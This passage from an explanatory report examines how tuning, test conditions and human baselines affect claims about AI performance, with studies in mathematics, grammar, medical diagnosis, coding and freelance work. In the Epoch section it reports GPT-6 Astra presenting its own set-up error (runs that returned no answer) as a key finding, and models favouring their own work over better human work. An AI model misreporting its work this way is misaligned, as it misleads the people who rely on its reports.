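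The cases leave little doubt that a strong model can now solve open mathematical problems without a person supplying ideas along the way. They are weaker evidence about other fields. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, suggests that OpenAI's system might not generalise because it might depend on Lean and on training data from a field where answers are easy to verify. His worst case, "no generality whatsoever", seems too strong given the breadth of the mathematics. But experts in medicine or law would have to do by hand the checking that a proof checker automates, so human labour could easily remain much higher in those fields.

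### What the unsolved problems hide

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. According to Leech and colleagues, it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems posed.

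Publishing only the successes hides how often the model succeeds and on which problems. It doesn't weaken any of the proofs, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what happened with the 3,600 other conjectures.

The model has about a 6% chance of solving a mathematician's new open problem if the problem is typical of OpenAI's 4,000, but judging whether it is typical requires knowing which problems the model failed on. The rate can change greatly with the list of problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The most natural explanation for the difference is that the earlier problems were easier or more carefully chosen.

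The cost per success also depends on the failures. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. If the failed problems cost as much as the solved ones, OpenAI paid for almost eleven attempts per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Even the upper figure is slightly less than the estimated cost above of METR's tuning for a single model.

A large pool of failed attempts also makes checking errors more serious. If a check wrongly passed 1% of the roughly 3,600 failures, it would let through about 36 false results, nearly one in ten of a release this size. A Lean certificate removes that risk from a proof, so the certificates matter more here than they would for a single paper that a dozen experts would read anyway.

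The day after the release, Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The figure of 4,000 mostly fills in the failure rate, but the ten prompts show only a little of the procedure. Disclosure is also incomplete in the smaller cases. Anthropic's employee was investigating several open problems in cryptography, but the 16 million tokens cover only the session that produced the algorithm, not any sessions that produced nothing.

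## Whether the people in the comparison had practised too

Human scores also depend on the set-up. Researchers have to recruit people, explain the task, and decide how long they get and what they may look up. If engineers tune a model for weeks and then give the same test to volunteers who have never seen one like it, they are comparing a practised machine with unpractised people. Sometimes the people have practised and the model hasn't, which in one well-known case made language models look worse than people at grammar.

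### What a human baseline depends on

A human baseline can be written in the same way as a model's score:

$$H = g(P;\ i,\ w,\ t,\ b,\ r)$$

$P$ is the group of people, including their expertise. The other symbols describe their set-up: the instructions $i$, the warm-up $w$, the tools $t$, the time and pay $b$, and the rule $r$ for how many attempts they get and how those attempts count. Pay matters because people who earn a fixed sum per question have a reason to hurry.

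The counting rule can decide the result by itself. Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of getting any question right, independently of one another. Their average is 60%. At least two of them are right 65% of the time, and at least one is right 94% of the time. A model that scores 75% beats the average person and the majority, but it falls well short of a team that can recognise a right answer when one member finds it. (Real people tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a real team would gain less.)

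The human teams in Palisade's hacking contests chose to enter, so they were probably keener and more skilled than a random sample of programmers.

### A grammar test with a warm-up for one side

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty," one clause sits inside another, so the reader has to match "keys" with "are" and "man" with "holds". The inner pair is harder because the plural noun "cabinets" comes right before "holds", which has to be singular.

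In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested eight language models on sentences like this. The models were nearly perfect when the inner subject was close to its verb. When a three-word phrase came between them, the models fell below chance, preferring the wrong verb more often than the right one. People had done better than chance in an earlier experiment by the same group. The results suggested that people could process nested grammar and the models could not.

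Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (first released in 2022) that the people and the models had been tested under different conditions. The experimenters had told the people to look for grammatical errors and given them 40 practice trials, with feedback on their mistakes. The practice covered every type of sentence in the real test, using different words. The models got no instructions and no examples.

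Lampinen gave large models a short prompt of example sentences in place of the practice trials. As in the earlier work, he then checked whether the model gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Who took the test | Preparation | Result on the hard sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Instructions and 40 practice trials with feedback | Better than chance |
| Eight earlier models | None | Below chance |
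| Large models, tested by Lampinen | A short prompt with a few example sentences | Better than the people |

The prompt contained much less than the human training, but the models still outperformed the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also varied the structures and vocabulary in the prompt, and the improvement remained, so it is unlikely that the models were copying a template from the examples. More likely, the examples showed them what sort of text they were dealing with, as the instructions had for the people.

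He then went back to the human data. On the hardest sentences, people may not have been better than chance at first either, so some of their apparent advantage in grammar could have come from practice at the test. The data were too limited to be sure.

These models are now several generations old, and the result matters today mainly as a lesson in experimental design. The original comparison measured people's performance after a warm-up and models' performance without one, then drew a conclusion about what linguists call competence.

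### Four times better than physicians, then twice

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a more recent case, and it is useful because Microsoft has tested physicians under two different sets of rules.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a text simulation. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper, which has access to the full case file, provides only the information requested. Another model marks the final diagnosis against a rubric that physicians wrote. The simulation also adds up what the tests would have cost.

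The 21 physicians in that study practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could take as long and order as many tests as they liked, but could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source. They got 19.9% of the diagnoses right, and the best of them got 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO scored 85.5%, and the company's announcement, King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), called this "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

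The ban made some sense because the original cases are online, where a physician with a search engine might have found the answer, and because many search engines now show AI-written summaries. But a physician with a baffling patient would normally look things up, and Nori and colleagues list the ban among the study's limitations.

Microsoft lifted it in a study published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study also added 325 more typical cases from emergency departments. The scores below come from the 2025 paper and, for the newer study, from Antipov's report in the Russian technology press, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026).

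| Study and cases | Physicians' conditions | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, hard cases | No outside sources | 19.9% | 85.5% | 66 |
| 2026, hard cases | No reference materials | 22.3% | 83.2% | 61 |
| 2026, hard cases | Reference materials and the internet | 36.1% | 83.2% | 47 |
| 2026, emergency cases | Working alone | 46.8% | 80.3% | 34 |

On the hard cases, the AI's advantage fell from more than four times to 2.3 times in sixteen months, although its score hardly changed. Most of the drop came from letting physicians consult reference materials. With them, physicians in the 2026 study scored 14 points higher than physicians without them, assuming the two groups were otherwise comparable.

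MAI-DxO still won easily. If some physicians came across the published cases online, that would have raised the human score, so it can't explain the AI's lead. The lead was smaller on the emergency cases, which are closer to what these physicians see at work.

All of these physicians had practised medicine, but the 2025 study gave them little chance to practise the test. They didn't learn whether their diagnoses were right, so they couldn't correct a bad strategy. They were asked to complete as many cases as possible, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The developers of MAI-DxO used 248 of the cases while designing it and kept the other 56 hidden until the design was final. The system did about as well on those 56, so they had not merely fitted it to the cases they knew. But they could learn what works in this simulation, such as checking what can be checked cheaply before ordering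 an expensive scan. A physician with 248 practice cases and the answers might have learned some of that too.

### What the virtual panel added

MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one language model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second picks tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth tracks costs and the fifth checks for errors. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

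DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling over for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, ordered a string of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's gastric bypass and low-fruit diet. It suggested scurvy, and a vitamin C test confirmed it.

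On average, though, the panel changed the accuracy only a little.

| Set-up | Accuracy on the hard cases | Estimated cost of tests and visits per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 alone, 2025 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone, 2026 | 78.9% | about $8,400 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO and a tighter budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

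(The cost for GPT-5 alone comes from Blanco (2026), in *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*, a post on a web host's blog.)

GPT-5 alone was 43 points ahead of physicians with reference materials, and the panel added 4. So the headline comparison depends much less on Microsoft's scaffold than the coverage suggests. In the *Science* study, books and internet access added about three times as many points to physicians' scores as the panel added to GPT-5's.

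The panel helped weaker models more. In 2025 it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, but the 3-point gain for o3 was too small to rule out chance. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel's benefits were also limited on the emergency cases. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) reports that, according to the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

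The clearer benefit is in cost, since the panel cut GPT-5's estimated bill by about $3,000 a case. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that diagnosis costs less when MAI-DxO plans it than when physicians do. That is true only of the versions with a tight budget. Without one, MAI-DxO spent $5,431 a case, compared with $4,725 for the physicians.

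The 85.5% from 2025 also reflects several attempts at each case. Several panels worked through the case separately, and another panel picked the final diagnosis. Each physician worked alone and gave one answer. The 21 physicians produced 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, or almost 14 per case, so a comparable human figure would require someone to choose the best of those 14. Nori and colleagues don't give that figure. It might have been much higher than the physicians' 19.9%, or only slightly higher if most of them failed on the same cases.

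### What simulated cases leave out

The simulation is much closer to medical practice than a multiple-choice exam, because the physician or the AI has to decide what to find out. But neither examines a patient or interprets a scan, and neither has to cope with a patient who forgets things or answers only half the question. The Gatekeeper is a language model that replies to precise requests in clear clinical language. Typing such requests is close to another language model's ordinary use, whereas family doctors are used to seeing patients in person.

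Every patient in the set of hard cases is also ill. A physician in a clinic spends much of the day recognising people who are basically healthy, so a system that always looks for a rare disease could do well on these cases but cause a lot of needless testing in a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find illness in healthy people.

Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with generalists, hospital physicians and emergency physicians who worked alone. The journal picks its cases because they are difficult and instructive, and a hospital would normally send them to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulations did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes. All 15 people who wrote the *Science* paper work for Microsoft and own its shares, as Antipov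 points out, and nobody else has yet repeated the study.

Microsoft's next step is a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while they receive their usual care, and researchers will compare its conclusions with those that physicians reach independently. The trial should answer several of these objections, but it can answer the one about specialist teams only if specialists take part.

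### What studies leave unreported

Microsoft's 2025 paper gives more information about its physicians than most studies do, which is why readers can criticise the comparison in such detail.

Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims of "superhuman" performance. The gaps concern basic matters, such as how researchers chose the people, whether they had enough of them, what training and instructions they gave, and how uncertain the resulting score was. (This is a different Wei from the one who introduced step-by-step prompting.)

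Their checklist covers a study from beginning to end, including whether people and models answered the same questions under comparable instructions, who the people were, how researchers recruited them, what they were paid, what help they had, and whether the analysis reports uncertainty for both people and models. Psychologists and survey researchers have long reported most of this, but machine learning papers often reduce it to one line in a results table.

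A more recent audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), counted some of these omissions in a narrower field. It examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks that ask AI models questions about images. Only 49 give any human baseline. Of those, only one states a time limit and only one, a different benchmark, gives the screen resolution. Both details can easily matter, since a person will see less in a three-second glance at a small picture than in a minute at a large monitor.

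Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

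### Equal conditions, or each side at its best

A comparison between people and AI can either give both sides the same instructions, examples, tools and time, or let each side prepare and work in whatever way suits it.

Equal conditions suit a question about ability. Lampinen wanted to know whether models can process nested grammar as well as people can, so he had to remove the difference in preparation before comparing their scores. When the question is who should do a job, it makes more sense to compare people and AI at their best. A hospital deciding who should handle difficult diagnoses would want to know how well physicians do with their books and how well the AI does in its strongest form.

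Identical rules do not always create equal conditions, though. In the 2025 study, nobody could use a search engine because Nori and colleagues wanted to measure physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". But a language model has already absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training, so a ban on textbooks barely affects it, while physicians lose something they rely on every week. Letting physicians consult references arguably made the conditions more equal, even though the rules were less alike.

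Giving both sides equal budgets doesn't work well either. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost of MAI-DxO at about 15 cents a case. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, 15 cents buys less than four seconds of it. If both sides get equal time instead, the AI might run dozens of panels while the physician reads one set of blood results. Study designers have to choose which resource to hold equal, and their choice favours one side.

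Comparing AI at its best with people at their best is difficult because nobody knows when either side has reached its best. A hospital could put ten specialists on one case for a month, or the physicians could use GPT-5 themselves, though the comparison would then no longer be between people and AI. Researchers stop at what they can afford, and they can easily stop sooner for the side that interests them less. AI developers have a strong incentive to keep tuning the model and much less incentive to keep coaching the people.

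The *Science* study supports the claim that MAI-DxO has a large advantage over generalists who work alone on hard text cases with reference materials. It doesn't settle what a hospital would gain by replacing or supplementing its specialist teams, because neither study tested a team. Nori and colleagues asked in 2025 whether to compare AI with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". Both comparisons are useful, the first to a clinic with one doctor and no specialist within 200 miles, and the second to a teaching hospital.

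### Whether training counts as practice

The obvious reply to the complaint that a model got no warm-up is that its whole training was one. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on human-sized amounts of language, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. On those figures, the model had more than 10,000 times as much exposure to language as the teenager, so 40 practice trials for the people seem minor by comparison.

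The counter-reply is that people have had a lot of training too. The physicians in the 2025 study had gone through medical school and then worked for a median of 12 years, and the adults in the grammar experiment had been speaking for decades. Evolution also gave them eyes, memory and perhaps some readiness for language. There is no agreed way to add all this up and compare it with the number of tokens a model was trained on.

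General training, unlike practice at the test, is part of who or what is being compared. Nobody becomes a physician without medical school, and an untrained language model produces gibberish. Practice at the test means learning what the examiner wants, how the interface works and which mistakes lose marks. Researchers can give that to both sides at little expense, and when only one side has it, the scores are hard to interpret. Training on trillions of tokens gave the earlier models no indication that they were taking a grammar test, just as 12 years in a clinic did not teach the physicians how to question the Gatekeeper.

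General training matters more when the claim is about learning. If a person needs ten minutes to get good at a game and a model needs a thousand years' worth of play to get equally good, they differ in an important way that the final scores don't show. ARC-AGI-3 uses first-time players for this reason. General training matters less for the diagnosis of scurvy, because a patient has little reason to care how much the system had to read.

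## Whether tuned results carry over to ordinary users and everyday work

The people who write a benchmark question choose the relevant facts, say what counts as an answer and prepare a marking scheme. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a headache, or hands an agent a job from the office, has to supply the facts, make a clear request and judge the reply without that help. (In Microsoft's tests of MAI-DxO, a simulated record-keeper supplied each fact on request.)

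For a user with no other way to reach the right answer, the chance of ending up with it is

$$\Pr(\text{user right}) = \Pr(\text{enough facts}) \times \Pr(\text{model right} \mid \text{enough facts}) \times \Pr(\text{user accepts} \mid \text{model right})$$

A benchmark measures only the middle factor, the model's accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time and the other two factors are 80% each, the user ends up right about 61% of the time. Tuning the model until it was always right would raise that only to 64%.

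### Medical questions from the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured this kind of loss in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a preregistered trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of medical situations, drawn from ten written by doctors, and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a randomly assigned model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

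| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models mentioned a relevant medical condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Taking 70% as typical, the success rate fell about 25 points when a layperson's messages replaced the full case description, and another 35 points when that person had to write down the final answer. Users left out symptoms, and the models misinterpreted some of the information they received. When a reply listed several possible conditions, users often chose the wrong one.

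Small differences between messages could also change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to get emergency care.

The column on next steps deserves more attention than it usually gets, because patients need to know whether to go to hospital more than they need the name of the illness. On that measure, people using the models scored only about 12 points lower than the models alone, which were wrong nearly half the time. Most of the failure therefore came from the models rather than from how people used them.

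All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. A newer model might ask for the missing symptoms and state its conclusion more firmly, which would reduce both losses. Higher exam scores can't show whether it does, because gaps in the models' medical knowledge were not what kept these users from naming the condition. Simulated patients can't show it reliably either, because when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the results did not predict how real people would fail. The trial also didn't train anyone to question a chatbot, so it can't show how much practice would have helped.

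### What users learn from a better model

Practice clearly helps in some tasks. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the two image experiments that Columbia Business School described, one on copying a target picture and the other on designing a logo. Each participant was randomly assigned one image generator and had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. Together, the participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. The logo designers worked from a short brief, such as one from a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley.

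To separate the users' contribution from the generator's, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for the old generator, DALL-E 2, and ran them on the new one, DALL-E 3. If $Q(m, p)$ is the average quality when generator $m$ gets prompts $p$, the gain from an upgrade splits into two parts:

$$Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{new}}) - Q(\text{old}, p_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{old}}) - Q(\text{old}, p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better generator}} + \underbrace{Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{new}}) - Q(\text{new}, p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better prompts}}$$

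| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the upgrade, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share from the better generator | 51% | 93% |
| Share from users' better prompts | 48% | 7% |
| Effect of automatic prompt rewriting | Cut the gain by 58% | No significant effect |

People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the additional words were as descriptive as the rest. The same prompts did not detectably improve DALL-E 2's images. So users had learned what worked with DALL-E 3 in particular, and a collection of good prompts may need revising whenever the model changes.

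The contrast between 48% and 7% exaggerates the difference in what the users achieved. Better prompts added roughly 0.09 standard deviations in the copying task and 0.04 in the logo task, while the generator's own contribution went from 0.10 to 0.53. Prompting looks unimportant for logos largely because the new generator was so much better at them. (The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different measures of quality. A language model judged the logos, and when the researchers asked people to do it, the people often disagreed with one another.)

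The last row of the table comes from a third group, who used DALL-E 3 as it normally runs, with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt before the generator receives it. The rewrites usually add detail, and the participants didn't know about them. The extra detail makes it harder to match a particular picture, though it does no harm to someone with a loose idea for a logo.

Upgrading from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 improved the weakest results most in both tasks, mainly because the generator itself was better. A better model can therefore narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users, even when skill still improves results.

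These participants also had unusually good conditions for learning. In the copying task, they saw the target and their latest attempt on the same screen, and an $8 bonus for the top fifth gave them a reason to keep trying. Someone asking a chatbot about a worrying symptom has no correct diagnosis to compare its reply with.

### Experienced programmers

Even experienced developers can misjudge whether AI saves them time. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer than without AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

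One possible explanation is that the developers hadn't practised enough with Cursor. Nearly all of them had used language models before, but fewer than half had used Cursor. METR found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI, which would fit a long learning curve, but this is only one person. Developers who know a project this well also have less to gain than most from a model that is new to the code.

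METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Since the first trial, the developers had gained experience and the tools had improved, and the new data can't separate these two effects.

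By then the experiment had also become hard to run, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. AI presumably helps most on those tasks, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. The 19% slowdown is a finding about the tools of early 2025, not current ones. The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and their measured times may last longer, since most users never time themselves.

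### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, like most coding benchmarks, grades solutions by running tests. In a software project, maintainers also read each proposed change (a pull request, or PR) and decide whether to merge it into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agent-written solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected roughly half.

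Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also had the maintainers review human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only about 68% of those, and METR scaled the agents' results to that baseline. For example, if the maintainers had approved 34% of an agent's solutions, the adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. With that gap, a model that scored 60% would produce acceptable code for about 36% of the problems. Many of the rejected solutions had basic functional errors, so the maintainers weren't objecting only to style. The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, though the evidence for this trend is weaker.

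METR doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, whereas a human contributor whose code falls short gets comments and tries again. Everyday work can therefore give a model more help than a benchmark does, and the agents might fix many of the rejected solutions if they had the reviewer's comments. But the maintainer would then be doing part of the practice, and that time has to be counted against the time the agent saves. The agents in this study were from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share of bad solutions has probably changed since.

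### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested newer models on work that its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task, with no human help.

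*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met 65% of the marking criteria. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows how much harm a missed criterion can do. GPT-6 Astra set too small a token budget for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who trusted the write-up would have published a set-up error as a discovery. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean and simple one.

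A draft that meets 65% of the criteria may still be useful, depending on how long it takes to check and repair. For a job that takes an employee ten hours, the draft saves four hours if checking and repair take six, and wastes two if they take twelve. We can't tell from the marks alone which is more common.

In November, Epoch tested six models again. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

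If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month. The statement that no model met the standard also slightly understates what the models can do. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one in a single try most of the time. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, it will keep showing that AI fails at the remaining ones. Epoch now partly automates the charting step in its daily work.

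### Freelance projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, covers a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

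| Date | Best result | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for the same model. The November result, at high reasoning effort, accompanies Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21% in the same comparison.

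This is probably the best available evidence that rising scores carry over to ordinary work. Clients wrote the briefs for human freelancers, and nobody adapted them for a model. Scores also rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, which would be very hard to explain by tuning alone.

Tuning did contribute, though. In July, the Center for AI Safety introduced a stronger set-up along with the new models. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and added a tool that let them see the screen, click and type. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip if the job needed one. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The Center found that this review loop improved results, but didn't say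 by how much.

The previous best result, 4.17%, came from Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, so the rise to 15.8% reflects both better models and a better set-up. Comparing two models from July removes most of that problem because both used the same scaffold. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, but Fable had a budget of $150 per project and Opus had $50, because Fable's tokens cost more.

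Clients can't easily predict which projects an agent will manage. On coding tasks, agents usually do worse the longer the work takes a person, but on these projects the success rate didn't fall with length. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, yet failed at tasks a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. A client therefore can't judge from a job's size whether to give it to an agent.

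The client also has to notice when the work is bad. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed the flaws in the model.

The Center tried to automate this judgement with an agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers set its threshold so that it agreed with human judges about earlier models, then applied it to newer models.

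| Model | Acceptable to human judges | Acceptable to the AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is somewhat useful for tracking progress. But a client who relied on it would have accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, and at least 28 of those would have been below professional standard, because human judges approved only 15. The judge's threshold was right for the models used to set it but failed on new ones, much as a tuned prompt can fail on held-out tasks.

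### When the set-up comes with the product

A reasonable reply to this is that ordinary users won't need to build an expert set-up, because companies will build it into their products. A good deal of evidence supports this. Models now reason step by step without a special prompt, and the memory settings that nearly tripled Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games were already part of OpenAI's products. The Center for AI Safety runs its index in Claude Code and Codex because public scaffolds have matured enough that it no longer sees a need to build its own.

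Users can also get impressive work from much less careful requests than before. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked the new Claude model for the most impressive thing he could show his newsletter readers, specifying only that it should have an immediate impact and fit into a post. Fable made a video with a twist ending from that one prompt, with no feedback, and he judged the video to be on the level of a human expert. This resembles the logo task, in which many different results would have been welcome and the better generator provided nearly all the gain. The model didn't need any facts from him that it couldn't guess, and he could tell whether he liked the video by watching it.

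Ready-made products therefore close much of the gap that comes from scaffolds, tools, memory and prompting tricks, but only when their defaults suit the user's purpose. By default, DALL-E 3 rewrote users' prompts without telling them, so they could hardly correct for it. For people who wanted to copy a picture, this rewriting removed more than half the benefit of the upgrade.

A company can include a reviewing agent in its product, but somebody still has to pay for the revisions. If every project in the July round had used its whole budget, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $600 with Opus 4.8 and $950 with Fable 5. Most projects finished under budget, so the actual costs were lower. They should keep falling as success rates rise and prices drop, and Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. Even so, a user on a cheap subscription may get a smaller model,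 or less reasoning effort, than was used for the headline result.

Products can also collect some of the missing facts by searching files and email or by asking questions. Access to the facts isn't always enough. Epoch's models had the background material a new employee would get, and Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style, but it didn't pick up what made those charts good. Other facts exist only in somebody's head, such as a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned or a client's unspoken dislike of a colour, so the product has to ask about them and the user has to answer well.

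Judging the result is the hardest part to hand over to an AI product. A product can run tests on code and check a sum, but the AI judge on the freelance projects accepted far too much, and the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own work to better human work. As models improve, judging their work may even become harder for users for a while. Mollick finds that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A novice can catch an obvious mistake, but it takes more expertise to see that a competent-looking research plan wouldn't answer the question.

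The gap between tuned results and what ordinary users get should close soonest where the request is simple, the facts are available and anyone can tell whether the result is good enough. Epoch's basic charts meet all three conditions, and Epoch has already begun to delegate them. For the Oxford participants' medical questions, which met none of the conditions, a better scaffold around the same model would have helped only if it had changed the conversation by drawing out the symptoms and making clear which answer to act on.

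## How to test and report a result that took tuning

A tuned score can drop when ordinary users take over. It may also have been too high already, because the set-up fitted quirks of the tasks the engineers were studying. The easiest way to guard against this is to set aside, before tuning starts, some tasks that nobody will look at.

### Keeping tasks back

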